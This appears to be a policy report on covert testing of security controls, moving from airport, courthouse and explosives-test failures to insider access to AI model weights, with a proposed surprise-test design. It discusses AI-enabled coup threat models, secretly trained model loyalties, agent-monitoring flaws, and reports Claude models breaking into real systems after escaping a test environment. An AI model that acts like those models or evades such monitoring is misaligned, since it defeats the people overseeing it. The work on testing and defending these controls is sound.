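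TSA managers denied ordering anyone to broadcast descriptions and blamed Covenant's employees. Covenant's staff gave the investigators evidence that the spoken orders came from a local TSA manager. The inspector general's auditors referred the TSA's involvement to their own criminal and misconduct investigators.

An employee in the control room ended the broadcasts in May 2004 by refusing to give out the descriptions and urging Covenant's managers to step in. Until January 2005, however, the control room still told checkpoint supervisors that tests had begun. A new protocol then barred it from doing so, but the TSA would still notify the control room, so secrecy depended on the staff with the cameras obeying the rule.

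Government testers visited the airport in four periods between August 2003 and May 2004. Their results may provide almost no information about the screeners, according to the leak formula given earlier.

### A warning to 388 people

In spring 2006 the DHS inspector general was testing access controls at 14 airports. His testers had visited Charleston and Savannah and were in Jacksonville when a warning about them began to circulate. The inspector general's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) found that airline security representatives had written it. The TSA's director for the Minneapolis airport forwarded it, under the title "TEST WARNING", to the office that distributes messages to the agency's field staff.

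On 28 April that office sent it to about 388 TSA users as a "Notice of Possible Security Test". It described two testers travelling as a couple with fake identity documents and boarding passes with altered dates, and said the woman's photo showed somebody of a different ethnicity. A senior official recalled the message after 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had read it. The recipients included four officials at three airports that the testers had not yet visited. Nobody told the inspector general, who still had 11 airports to test and could have changed his testers or methods.

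In November 2007 the head of the TSA, Kip Hawley, told Congress that sending the message was a mistake but that there had been "no tip off, no cheating", according to Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing* (2007). The agency argued that the employee who sent it believed the couple might be impostors. This defence has some merit, because if two strangers had been travelling between airports with fake documents, it would have been right to warn the other airports quickly.

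The DHS Office of Inspector General noted that the TSA had not warned the FBI, the air marshals or its own intelligence staff, as it surely would have if the impostors had been real. The message also named the Department of Transportation and the aviation regulator as the likely testers. These facts make it hard to believe that everyone who handled the message took the couple for criminals. The investigation didn't establish whether any screener acted on the warning, so it is unclear whether the results at the remaining airports were sound.

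The inspector general chose to keep telling the TSA's airport directors about tests in advance, as a courtesy and to avoid disrupting the airports. This is risky because an airport director had forwarded the warning in 2006. Word of the TSA's own tests also spread from one airport to the next. After an investigation of testing in Jackson, Mississippi, the TSA ended its practice of sending undercover teams to several neighbouring airports at about the same time, according to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing*.

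### Explosive in a stranger's luggage

Covert tests can also harm bystanders. On 2 January 2010, border police at Poprad-Tatry airport in Slovakia tested sniffer dogs by hiding real explosive in passengers' luggage without telling them. One passenger, a 49-year-old electrician, flew home to Dublin with about 95 grams of it.

Accounts of what went wrong differ. The Associated Press' *Slovak man takes hidden explosive on Dublin flight* reported that police had used nine passengers' bags and detected eight. The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors* gives the Slovak interior ministry's version, in which a dog found the explosive and its handler removed one batch, but he was then called to another job and forgot to go back for the rest.

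The officer told the airport when he realised his mistake but didn't tell his superiors until Monday, according to The Slovak Spectator (2010). The Slovaks said the airport had warned Dublin airport by telex during the flight, and Dublin had searched for the explosive and missed it. The Irish police didn't act until Tuesday, when they raided the man's flat and held him for several hours. HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane* reported that they were at first led to believe he might be a terrorist.

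Slovakia's interior minister expressed regret to the Irish government for the mistake and the three-day delay in alerting it. In February he banned police from putting real explosives in travellers' luggage but kept the dog training, The Slovak Spectator reported. In July the ministry agreed to compensate the passenger.

Dogs need something to smell, so a dummy that works for an X-ray test is useless for testing them. The ban was a sensible fix because police can still hide a real sample in a bag of their own that never boards a plane. Even under the old practice, checking a written count of the samples before each departure would have caught the mistake.

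### The courthouse in Iowa

Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a security company that the Iowa Judicial Branch had hired to test how well the state's courts protected their data. On the night of 11 September 2019, they set off an alarm in the Dallas County Courthouse. Sheriff's deputies responded and arrested them, although the two men had written permission for what they were doing.

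The testers carried a letter of authorisation from the judicial branch. Their court filing, *Statement of Facts* (2026), calls this a "get out of jail free" letter, meant to stop the police from wrongly arresting testers for work that looks like a crime. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), maintains in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six officers had told them they were free to go. Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and had them charged with burglary, insisting that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such a test.

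He had a point about the building. The county owns the courthouse and provides its security, and county offices with no connection to the courts also use it. Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summary records that nobody had told county officials about the test. That summary also describes how the contract came about:

- Coalfire drafted it, and the judicial branch's lawyers never reviewed it.
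- It allowed lockpicking, which court officials expected the testers to use only on areas the courts controlled.
- It required approval for tests outside 6 am to 6 pm, and the judicial branch knew of no request for one.
- It listed areas of the judicial branch's own building that were off limits, but none in the county courthouses.

In 2015 Coalfire tested the courts under a similar contract without trouble, because its testers worked during business hours and stayed in areas the courts controlled. Somebody told the company that year that the courthouses didn't belong to the judicial branch, but perhaps nobody repeated this in 2019. The testers, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), give a different account of what the client wanted, maintaining in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that it had authorised physical attacks at five sites.

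An outside law firm hired by the judicial branch concluded that the contract was ambiguous and the project poorly managed, according to Associated Press (2019). The chief justice apologised to the legislature. He banned break-ins and after-hours entry in future tests, and required legal review of the contracts and input from sheriffs. These rules should prevent another arrest, but they also rule out testing a courthouse at night, when a burglar would come. The ban covers the kind of test that had just found a weakness, since the men had entered the Polk County Courthouse and the building that houses the state supreme court undetected.

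Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespassing and then dropped them. The men sued the county and the sheriff, and settled in January 2026 for $600,000. They regard the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised, but it doesn't resolve whether the judicial branch's letter was valid in a building the branch didn't own.

Sheriffs and the state patrol told the legislature that officers who answer an alarm assume a crime is in progress, and that a test they don't know about could get someone hurt.

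### Safeguards, and where they conflict

| Cause | Where it appeared | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people know | Y-12 in 2012; the 2006 message | Give details to a few named people, in a form they can't forward |
| The people who see the plan gain from a pass | Y-12 in 2003; San Francisco | Keep them out of the final choice of scenario |
| One body grants authority that another rejects | Iowa | Get written consent from whoever owns the site and whoever guards it |
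| Live dangerous material | Slovakia | Use a dummy, or keep the real item in the testers' own bags and count it |

Each person who knows about a test adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose everyone who knows has a 2% chance of telling a defender, independently of the others. If 5 people know, the chance of a leak is about 10%, and if 50 know, it is about 64%. A contractor's manager whose fee depends on the result might have a 20% chance. Telling that manager would add as much risk as telling about 11 people with nothing to gain.

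An overseer often needs the contractor's knowledge, as the DOE's inspectors did in 2012. The overseer could have the contractor check 20 scenarios for safety and accuracy, then draw four at random on the day of the test. A written test could work the same way, with the contractor reviewing 300 questions and the overseer asking 30 of them. A leak would then do less harm, because a guard who memorised all 300 answers would have learned a good part of the job.

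It is harder to get consent while keeping a test secret. Sheriff Leonard's deputies answered the courthouse alarm, so asking his permission would have meant telling the head of the defenders about the test. An overseer can reduce this problem by getting consent long before the test and not revealing the date. The sheriff could agree in January that testers may enter the building with lockpicks on some night that year. The testers would then tell one senior officer just before they went in, much as the TSA's testers alert airport police. An authorisation letter also needs a telephone number for somebody whose authority the police already accept. On the night of the courthouse test, a judicial branch employee asked Leonard to release the men, but he didn't accept that the judicial branch could authorise the test.

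No routine check uncovered any of the leaks. A manager doubted a result, an inspector happened to see a document in a car, and a member of Congress asked about an email 18 months after the TSA sent it. In San Francisco, a screener complained in November 2004 to Covenant and the TSA, the organisations he was accusing. The inspector general received the case the following February, the month the screener sued for wrongful dismissal. An overseer who wants to hear about leaks should let staff report them to her directly and protect the jobs of those who do. She should also require anyone who learns of a test by accident to tell her at once, while she can still change the testers, the method or the date.

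## What is known about access controls at AI companies

No overseer has publicly reported covertly testing who can access an AI company's models. The public evidence consists of the companies' descriptions of their own controls, a few outside reviews and accounts of real incidents. The companies mostly describe how their controls are designed. The incidents reveal more about how controls work in practice, but only those that somebody noticed and made public are known.

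Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which published a report on its own lapses in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. Anthropic's longer list of known faults is therefore weak evidence that its controls are worse than those of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

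### Kinds of unauthorised access

Copying the weights is the most obvious kind. But somebody can also misuse a model without copying it, by:

- using a model that the company hasn't released, or a version with its safeguards removed
- using a model with the logging switched off, so that nobody can check later what he asked for
- changing a model secretly, for example by training it to serve one person's interests

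A two-person rule on the weights file only stops people from copying the weights. Employees can query an internal model without accessing the file, so an overseer who tests the rule does not learn whether anyone would notice those queries.

### Why some writers fear the people in charge

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that the people most likely to seize power with AI are the leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that this could happen even in an established democracy. The paper is concerned with future systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

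Seizing power normally takes the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Davidson and his colleagues identify three ways AI could change that. Leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them. Somebody could secretly change a model to give it a loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities, which may involve using an unreleased model without records.

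The argument that a chief executive could use AI to take over a country depends on systems more capable than today's, and the executive would need more than a capable AI model. But a company has good reason to restrict its leaders' access even if they would never attempt a coup, because an account with no limits is just as dangerous if someone steals the chief executive's password.

A company's rules may also let its chief executive order engineers to remove a model's safeguards for his own use. No control has failed when they do so. A covert test couldn't expose this weakness because the tester would have no rule to break, but the overseer would find it by reading the policy.

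### What Anthropic has promised

In October 2024 Anthropic outlined the security it planned for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The outline, which is still on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy web page (Anthropic, 2026), included a version of the two-person rule. An employee who wanted access to model weights would need a hardware security device, a stated reason and another employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait and to work with outside red teams to simulate sophisticated attacks, including by insiders.

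These plans were sensible, but Anthropic described them as non-binding. The red teams would also be the company's partners, so their tests would be company tests rather than tests by an overseer.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections were meant to stop. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a government's influence. An amended footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. Other employees stayed in scope, along with criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety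 Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company put ASL-3 into effect the same month, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

"Sophisticated" in this footnote describes a person's access, not her skill. An ordinary engineer who can ask for the weights to run a training job belongs to the excluded group, even though a two-person rule exists to stop people like her. The rule still applies to her, but Anthropic did not claim that its controls would stop her. Admitting this is better than overclaiming. However, an overseer who held the company only to this standard couldn't count a theft by that engineer as a failure.

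Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. In Version 3.4 (2026), the company promises to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections. It lists stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

One recommendation is that by the time AI systems can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks AI systems could reach this point as soon as early 2027, and expects the recommendation to require controls on all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO".

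This recommendation comes closest to answering Davidson and his colleagues, but Anthropic has promised to act on it only under certain conditions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has a clear lead over its competitors. If all its serious competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies in a close race with a competitor that lacks strong safety measures.

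Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing, but a weaker one against controls on leaders. Splitting up research so that no one can see all of it would slow everyone down, but requiring a second signature on the chief executive's requests would hardly help a rival catch up.

### RAND's security levels

For the most dangerous models, Anthropic's industry recommendations call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, defined five security levels for model weights according to the attackers a company could withstand:

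| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, while ASL-3 excludes insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

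A company that claims to meet one of these levels is predicting that it could stop attacks it may never have faced. A live test can't confirm that the company would withstand a foreign intelligence service, but if testers reach the weights in a few weeks on a small budget, they have shown that a government could too.

### Goals for 2027

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims by 1 January 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements. It treats the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

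The company removes some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees receive the complete version. The redactions therefore do not protect against an employee who later decides to steal something.

According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company worries that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training. By October 2026 it had built a prototype, running on its live service, that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Related checks on its internal traffic have caught one rare and harmless fault. The prototype should help against somebody who swaps in an altered model, but it wouldn't detect a secret loyalty trained in earlier, because the approved weights would already contain it.

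In October 2026 Anthropic also announced that it had met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming". That work tested the filters that block questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's automated attacker was tested on eight questions against three generations of filters, and it did at least as well as the best human in all 24 combinations. These results are good evidence about how easily a user can trick the filters, but not about whether an employee could turn them off.

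### What outsiders have reviewed

Outside reviewers have mostly worked from documents. METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

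METR's willingness to disagree in public makes its reviews more credible. But both reviews were about what the models might do, not whether an employee could take the weights.

The policy's regular reviews have a similar limit. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. In Anthropic's words, the check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It is more like the paper audits discussed earlier than an attempt to break in.

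Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need, the company must get an outside review. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see nearly everything in the report, and they can publish their criticisms. These are good safeguards for reviewing the report's argument, but the rules don't require reviewers to test any of the controls it describes.

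Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

Anthropic asked one of its models to review a draft of the August report. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. It wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. But the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, and it could find only problems that had left a trace in the records.

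METR has come closest to a live test by outsiders. Its researchers spent three weeks red-teaming Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Safety Breaches Discovered as Anthropic's New 'Claude Mythos' Model Leaks*. Such work can uncover flaws like the environment variable, described earlier, that hid agents' traffic. But the exercise did not test whether an engineer could talk a colleague into approving a copy.

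In autumn 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with more access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It also promised to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access. Embedded evaluators could point covert testers to weak routes, but staff would recognise evaluators who ran the tests themselves.

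### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described a breach of the access limits on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered the model only to a small group of organisations, including Apple, Amazon and JPMorgan Chase, because it considered the model so good at finding software flaws. According to an unnamed source and documents that Bloomberg saw, a few members of a private online forum had gained access on the day the company announced the limited release. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed that they had been using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

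Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. It had found no sign that the problem extended beyond the vendor, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

The August report probably describes the same breach, although The Next Web's summary doesn't link the two. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They had then used models outside their assigned work. Access remained possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Nobody took any model weights or customer data.

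Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos had already been exposed for about two weeks. The breach was a rough, unplanned test of the company's ability to detect misuse, and on this occasion the warning came from an outsider. Like any single failed test, it is weak evidence of how often the company's monitoring catches misuse.

### Eleven months without filters or logs

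The August report also disclosed a larger gap, involving people who had permission to use the models. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and uses their feedback in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking anything and switched off the logging, so the flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out somebody who wanted to build a weapon. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor.

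After Anthropic found the gap, it had a model search every message people sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors deliberately ask for dangerous things. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clear misuse.

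This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming conversations. According to Anthropic, a red-teaming job was the way in for a would-be attacker, and staff read only 30 of the 378 conversations where he would have hidden. Finding nothing in those 30 is compatible with up to about 35 bad conversations among the 378, at the 95% level used earlier. Reading all of them might not have helped much, since an attacker in that job would ask the same questions as his honest colleagues.

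The gap also shows the limits of reviewing documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the filters were still off, listed them among the company's protections and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. The assessment did not take the feedback platforms into account. A reviewer checking its reasoning would have started with the same omission, while a tester who took a contractor's job and asked a question the filters were meant to block could have found the gap in an afternoon.

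Anthropic later corrected the February rating from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Partners and suppliers

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions. The company had removed the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup then let them reach the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The environment meant to contain the models had failed, but nobody had gained unauthorised access to them. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without those safeguards.

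In October, Abdullahi (2026) relayed a claim in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Business systems need not hold any model weights, so this is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights.

In each of these cases the weak point involved a vendor, a contractor, a partner or outside software. An overseer who tested only the company's own engineers would have missed all of these weak points. But the sample may be skewed, because outsiders are more likely than employees to talk to journalists.

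### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It makes large developers publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. A company can comply by publishing its practices and following them, and the act as passed requires neither an audit nor a live test.

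SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Developers would therefore not have to report a theft of weights that had not yet killed or injured anyone, although an overseer would want to know about it at once.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. It also requires them to adversarially test the model itself, for example by trying to make it give dangerous answers. A company could do that thoroughly without testing whether its staff would approve a suspicious request for the model's weights.

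The voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act is more specific than the act itself. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. The code also includes outside security reviews and red-teaming as ways to check that the protections work, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the tests secret from staff. Neither the act nor the code has an equivalent of the covert simulated attacks that the EU requires its largest banks to undergo.

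## How a surprise test of access to AI models could work

Several groups have proposed simulated attacks on AI companies, but they don't specify how an overseer would covertly test a company's own staff. The hypothetical design below shows one way to do this, using practices from nuclear plants, airports, banks and federal agencies.

### What researchers have proposed

In 2024 RAND advised AI companies to let fewer people reach their model weights, to run insider-threat programmes, and to have outside red teams imitate the attackers they expect. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Security Priorities* and call for governments to run red teams against the leading AI companies, because a government can draw on intelligence about real attackers. They also want written standards that allow testers to deceive staff and, when imitating the strongest attackers, to start with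 an insider's login. The standards would specify when testers may work without the security team's knowledge, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to a covert test.

Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI companies and governments, so the recommendations could bring it business. The authors disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The advice to prefer government testers to commercial ones is more credible because it runs partly against Irregular's interest.

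Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that American intelligence agencies first test one or two companies that volunteer, then add two or three more in the second year. By the third year, the tests could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* and put unannounced inspections only at the highest, which is meant to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors. In January 2026 they thought this level was infeasible but might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. For now, they recommend that the most advanced companies aim for the second level, which relies on documents, staff interviews and tests of the models.

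Ruling out all deception is probably a long way off, since it would take tamper-evident records of everything a company's computers do. But an overseer needs no new technology to ask an engineer to skip an approval, and could start tests of that kind years before the rest of the top level is ready.

Europe may already have a legal basis for such tests. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the EU's code of practice for AI developers has companies check their insider-threat protections with "personnel integrity testing". A covert request to break a rule would be one way to do that. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may influence what governments elsewhere expect.

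### The mandate and the people who know

Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 60 of whom can approve access to its restricted models and their weights. Suppose also that a law lets a regulator test the company at any time without asking its chief executive, much as CISA can test federal agencies. The law protects testers from prosecution if they follow its rules, which forbid them to bribe or threaten anyone. It also sets deadlines for the company to fix any weaknesses the testers find.

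The regulator chooses the testers from a list of accredited firms and pays them from a levy on all the companies it oversees. Unlike testers of European banks, these testers don't depend on the companies they have tested for their next contract. Brundage and colleagues also want auditing to move away from direct payment by the audited company, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit.

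A tester with a new account would stand out, so the testers recruit volunteers who already work at the company. Each volunteer carries a letter of authorisation with a telephone number for the regulator's duty officer. The company's head of security and the local police have already agreed to accept this officer's word that a test is authorised, but they are not told the dates of any tests.

The control team has three members. One is an engineer from outside the security team, who prepares the files and makes sure any access a volunteer gains leads to an empty system. The others are a company lawyer and an independent director (a board member who doesn't work for the company). Only the engineer learns of each attempt beforehand. The lawyer and the director can call the duty officer at any hour and find out within minutes whether an incident is a test.

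### Who the testers imitate

This test needs something like the design basis threat that nuclear plants have. RAND's third security level is a reasonable start. Banerjee and Aarne describe the attackers at that level as disgruntled employees, or criminal groups of about ten experienced people with up to $1 million to spend.

In the illustration, the threat is an employee or contractor who wants to use or copy a restricted model, working alone or with one accomplice. This includes people who can request access to the weights, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out. It excludes a foreign intelligence service that has spent years cultivating an insider, because the testers couldn't imitate one. The company can comment on the threat description, but the regulator decides what it covers and publishes its reasons for leaving anything out. The American nuclear regulator's reasons for shortening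 its weapons list in 2003 were much harder to follow.

The description should also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and may have the same access as an employee. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) warns that existing insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted to these agents. The testers could use an agent that already works inside the company to make some of the requests.

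### Four scenarios

| What the volunteer does | What counts as detection | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a restricted model that her job doesn't require | The approver refuses and records why | Any access she wins leads to an empty system |
| Uses a colleague's account, with his consent, to ask for a restricted model | The request fails, and the security team learns within a day that the wrong person was using the account | The colleague can end the attempt at any moment |
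| Asks a colleague to skip a required approval | He refuses and reports it within a day | She offers no money, makes no threats and stops at the first refusal |
| Moves a marked, harmless file that stands in for model weights | Software or an analyst stops the transfer, and somebody starts to investigate within a day | The file holds random numbers and goes to a machine the regulator controls |

The standard for the first scenario is lower because an honest person might make the same request by mistake. If approvers had to report every request they turned down, the security team would soon ignore the reports. Nobody borrows an account or asks to skip an approval by mistake, so those attempts should reach the security team. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) already calls for companies to restrict account sharing, so the second scenario would test a written rule.

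If an alarm goes off only after the file has been taken, the testers count it as a miss and note how late it was, because a thief needs only one copy. They also score reporting an attempt separately from stopping it.

### When a test has to stop

Volunteers never touch real weights and never use the access they win. The regulator or any member of the control team ends an attempt at once if:

- a real security incident begins
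- somebody calls the police
- the company starts to discipline the volunteer or the colleague she approached
- the colleague offers to do something worse than she asked, such as copying the weights himself

The last of these would be awkward because the regulator couldn't ignore the offer, but the offer raises the same worry about entrapment as a fake bribe. The rules should settle in advance what happens next. A sensible rule would let the company remove the employee's access to sensitive systems but not dismiss him on the test alone.

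If a volunteer finds a flaw that a real thief could use that day, the testers tell the control team immediately and give up the rest of that scenario, as CISA's team did when it found the outdated server.

### What a year of results would support

Every working day, a separate random draw for each scenario gives a 1 in 20 chance that the testers attempt it. The regulator publishes the odds but keeps the draws secret. With 250 working days a year, this gives about 50 attempts a year across the four scenarios.

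Suppose testers make 48 attempts in a year, 12 in each of four scenarios, and the defenders catch them all. By the formula for unbroken runs, this record supports a detection rate of at least 94% across all the scenarios combined, but only 78% for each one alone. The 78% matters more because a thief can pick whichever route the defenders handle worst. Supporting 95% for every scenario would take 59 attempts in each, all caught, or 236 a year, nearly one every working day.

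If the defenders miss one of 12 attempts, the regulator can conclude only that they catch at least 66% of attempts in that scenario. But the regulator then knows a route that works and can find out why.

The effect of a leak depends on who talked. If one volunteer tells a friend about her attempt, the regulator discards that result, and the other 47 still support a catch rate of at least 94%. If the engineer tells the security team how to recognise the marked files, all 12 marked-file results are worthless and the company has no evidence about moved files for the year. If he instead admits in December that he has been warning approvers and analysts since July, the regulator has to discard every catch since then, perhaps half of the year's. The remaining 24 support a catch rate of at least 88% overall and 61% for each scenario.

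If staff learn about a surprise test in advance, catching the attempt no longer shows that they would have caught it without warning. A missed attempt still counts as a failure, and it is more worrying than a miss by staff who had no warning.

### The report

The regulator sends its report to the independent directors and the head of security on the same day, so that neither can keep it from the other. The report lists the attempts in each scenario, how many the defenders stopped, how many they reported and how long that took. It identifies defenders by team, not by name. For each miss, it gives the cause, the person responsible for the repair and a deadline. Gekker and colleagues suggest two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other serious ones, followed by a retest. The retest is the most valuable thing this illustration adds to European bank testing, which doesn't require one.

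Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of their red-team exercises and share anonymised lessons among companies. Classifying the methods makes sense, but the regulator should still publish how many attempts were made and caught in each scenario, much as the American nuclear regulator published its totals. Without these figures, the public would have to rely on the company's own account. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies include the results of security red-teaming in their own risk reports. It adds that a breach of measures that looked adequate on paper should lower confidence in assurances on paper. A failure to detect a covert attempt should lower confidence in the same way.

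### Do the scenarios resemble real misuse?

The test assumes that its scenarios are close to what a real insider would do, and public incidents only partly support that assumption. The people who gained access to Claude Mythos worked for outside vendors, and the 11-month gap in Anthropic's filters came from a wrong setting. Volunteers recruited only among employees would probably have found neither problem, so the volunteers in the illustration include contractors. The regulator should also replace one scenario each year with one based on recent incidents, and keep the other three so that it can compare results across years.

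*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the methods behind a model, unlike its weights, don't sit in a single file, and that somebody can pass some of them on in a short conversation. Such a conversation leaves nothing to detect, and a marked file can't simulate it, so a company could catch every transfer in the test and still lose its most valuable research.

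The scenarios also don't test whether someone could secretly alter a model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that specialist firms try this on copies of the company's training systems, since corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars. They are unsure whether a copy is realistic enough. It probably is for testing the technical defences, but as with the Interior Department's copied system, the test would show little about whether busy staff would notice the tampering.

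Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether organisations that do well in security assessments actually suffer fewer incidents. Known thefts from AI companies are so rare that such a study might take many years. Until then, a clean record is evidence about only four kinds of attempt, and the regulator has to rely on its own judgement of how much of the danger they cover.

### Secrecy in a small company

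Secrecy is harder to keep at an AI company than at an airport. Airport testers are strangers who leave afterwards, but the volunteers who run tests at an AI company keep working there. When a colleague reports a volunteer, the control team has to clear her name quickly, and the people around her then know what she was doing.

Testers run out of volunteers faster when the defenders are better. Of the 48 attempts, 36 are in scenarios where a detection involves a report. If the defenders catch 90% of those, they expose about 32 volunteers a year. That is tolerable among 2,000 employees, but in a company of 150, a fifth of the staff would have been exposed as testers within a year, and everybody would treat every odd request as a test.

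A small company also has few people to test. If five people approve all access, 36 requests a year go to the same five, so the results depend more on those individuals than the number of requests suggests. The problem is worse if an AI system approves access, because 12 similar requests to one system may reveal little more than a single request would. Gekker and colleagues add that having one AI agent act and another approve is a weaker check than using two people, since agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

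A small company might manage eight test attempts a year, and catching all of them would support a detection rate of only 69%. The tests would still be worth running, mainly as a deterrent. Staff who suspect every odd request are hard for a thief to exploit, even if their alertness makes it impossible to measure how they would behave without the tests.

### Judging success without exposing secrets

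A regulator can run most of the test without learning a company's secrets, which companies will worry about. The marked file contains nothing of value, and the regulator can recognise it by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The volunteers can tell the regulator whether a colleague refused.

The main difficulty is finding out what the security team noticed. Its alarm records would show an attacker what the company fails to detect, so the company will want to release only the entries for the days of the attempts. But if it learns those dates first, it could edit the entries or add false ones. To prevent this, the company could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's full alarm log every night. After an attempt, it would hand over that day's log, and the regulator could check that the log still matched its fingerprint. The regulator would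 see records only for the days of the attempts, about 48 a year.

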